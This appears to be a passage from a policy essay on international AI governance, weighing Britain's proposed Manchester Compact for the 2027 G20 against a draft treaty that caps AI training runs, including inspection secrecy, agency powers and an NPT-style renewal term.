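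Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the agreement when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from criminals. The AI Security Institute will publish suggested standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

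The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes the United States, China and the European Union, where nearly every frontier developer is based. But the announcement contains no threshold, release date or penalty. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks are slow, British developers could be waiting for both international and domestic rules.

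### Secrets, power and a lasting freeze

Inspections strong enough to catch cheating would expose commercial and military secrets. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to hand over its training code and, on request, copies of the unfinished model. The agency would promise confidentiality and could look at the training data only under supervision, but its files would still be an obvious target for thieves. The draft also lets the agency treat data centres differently if they matter to national security. No military power would be likely to sign without some exception of this kind, but a classified data centre is also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

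Critics also worry that a treaty would concentrate power in whoever enforces it. The draft answers part of this concern well, because its training cap binds governments and their armies as well as companies, so nobody could legally build a stronger model than anyone else. But the agency would be powerful. Its director could change the boundaries of forbidden research overnight, and the change would last 30 days before the council had to approve it. The milder treaty gives its officials much less authority but leaves the best models with a few companies and their governments. Its members would rely on hosted access that those governments could try to cut off.

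The draft would last indefinitely, and one state could block any amendment to its main articles. A majority of the council could raise the numerical limits, but the draft sets no test for when superintelligence is safe enough to build. People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger will consider a freeze of several decades a small loss. Anyone who thinks the danger is small, or that researchers could solve the problem in ten years, has to count the medical discoveries and other benefits the world would lose in the meantime.

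The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a compromise. Its initial term was 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. An AI treaty could run for ten years and then lapse unless two thirds of its members renewed it, so a freeze could become permanent only if governments kept renewing it. States might secretly prepare to race when the treaty expired, so inspections would have to be strictest in its last few years.
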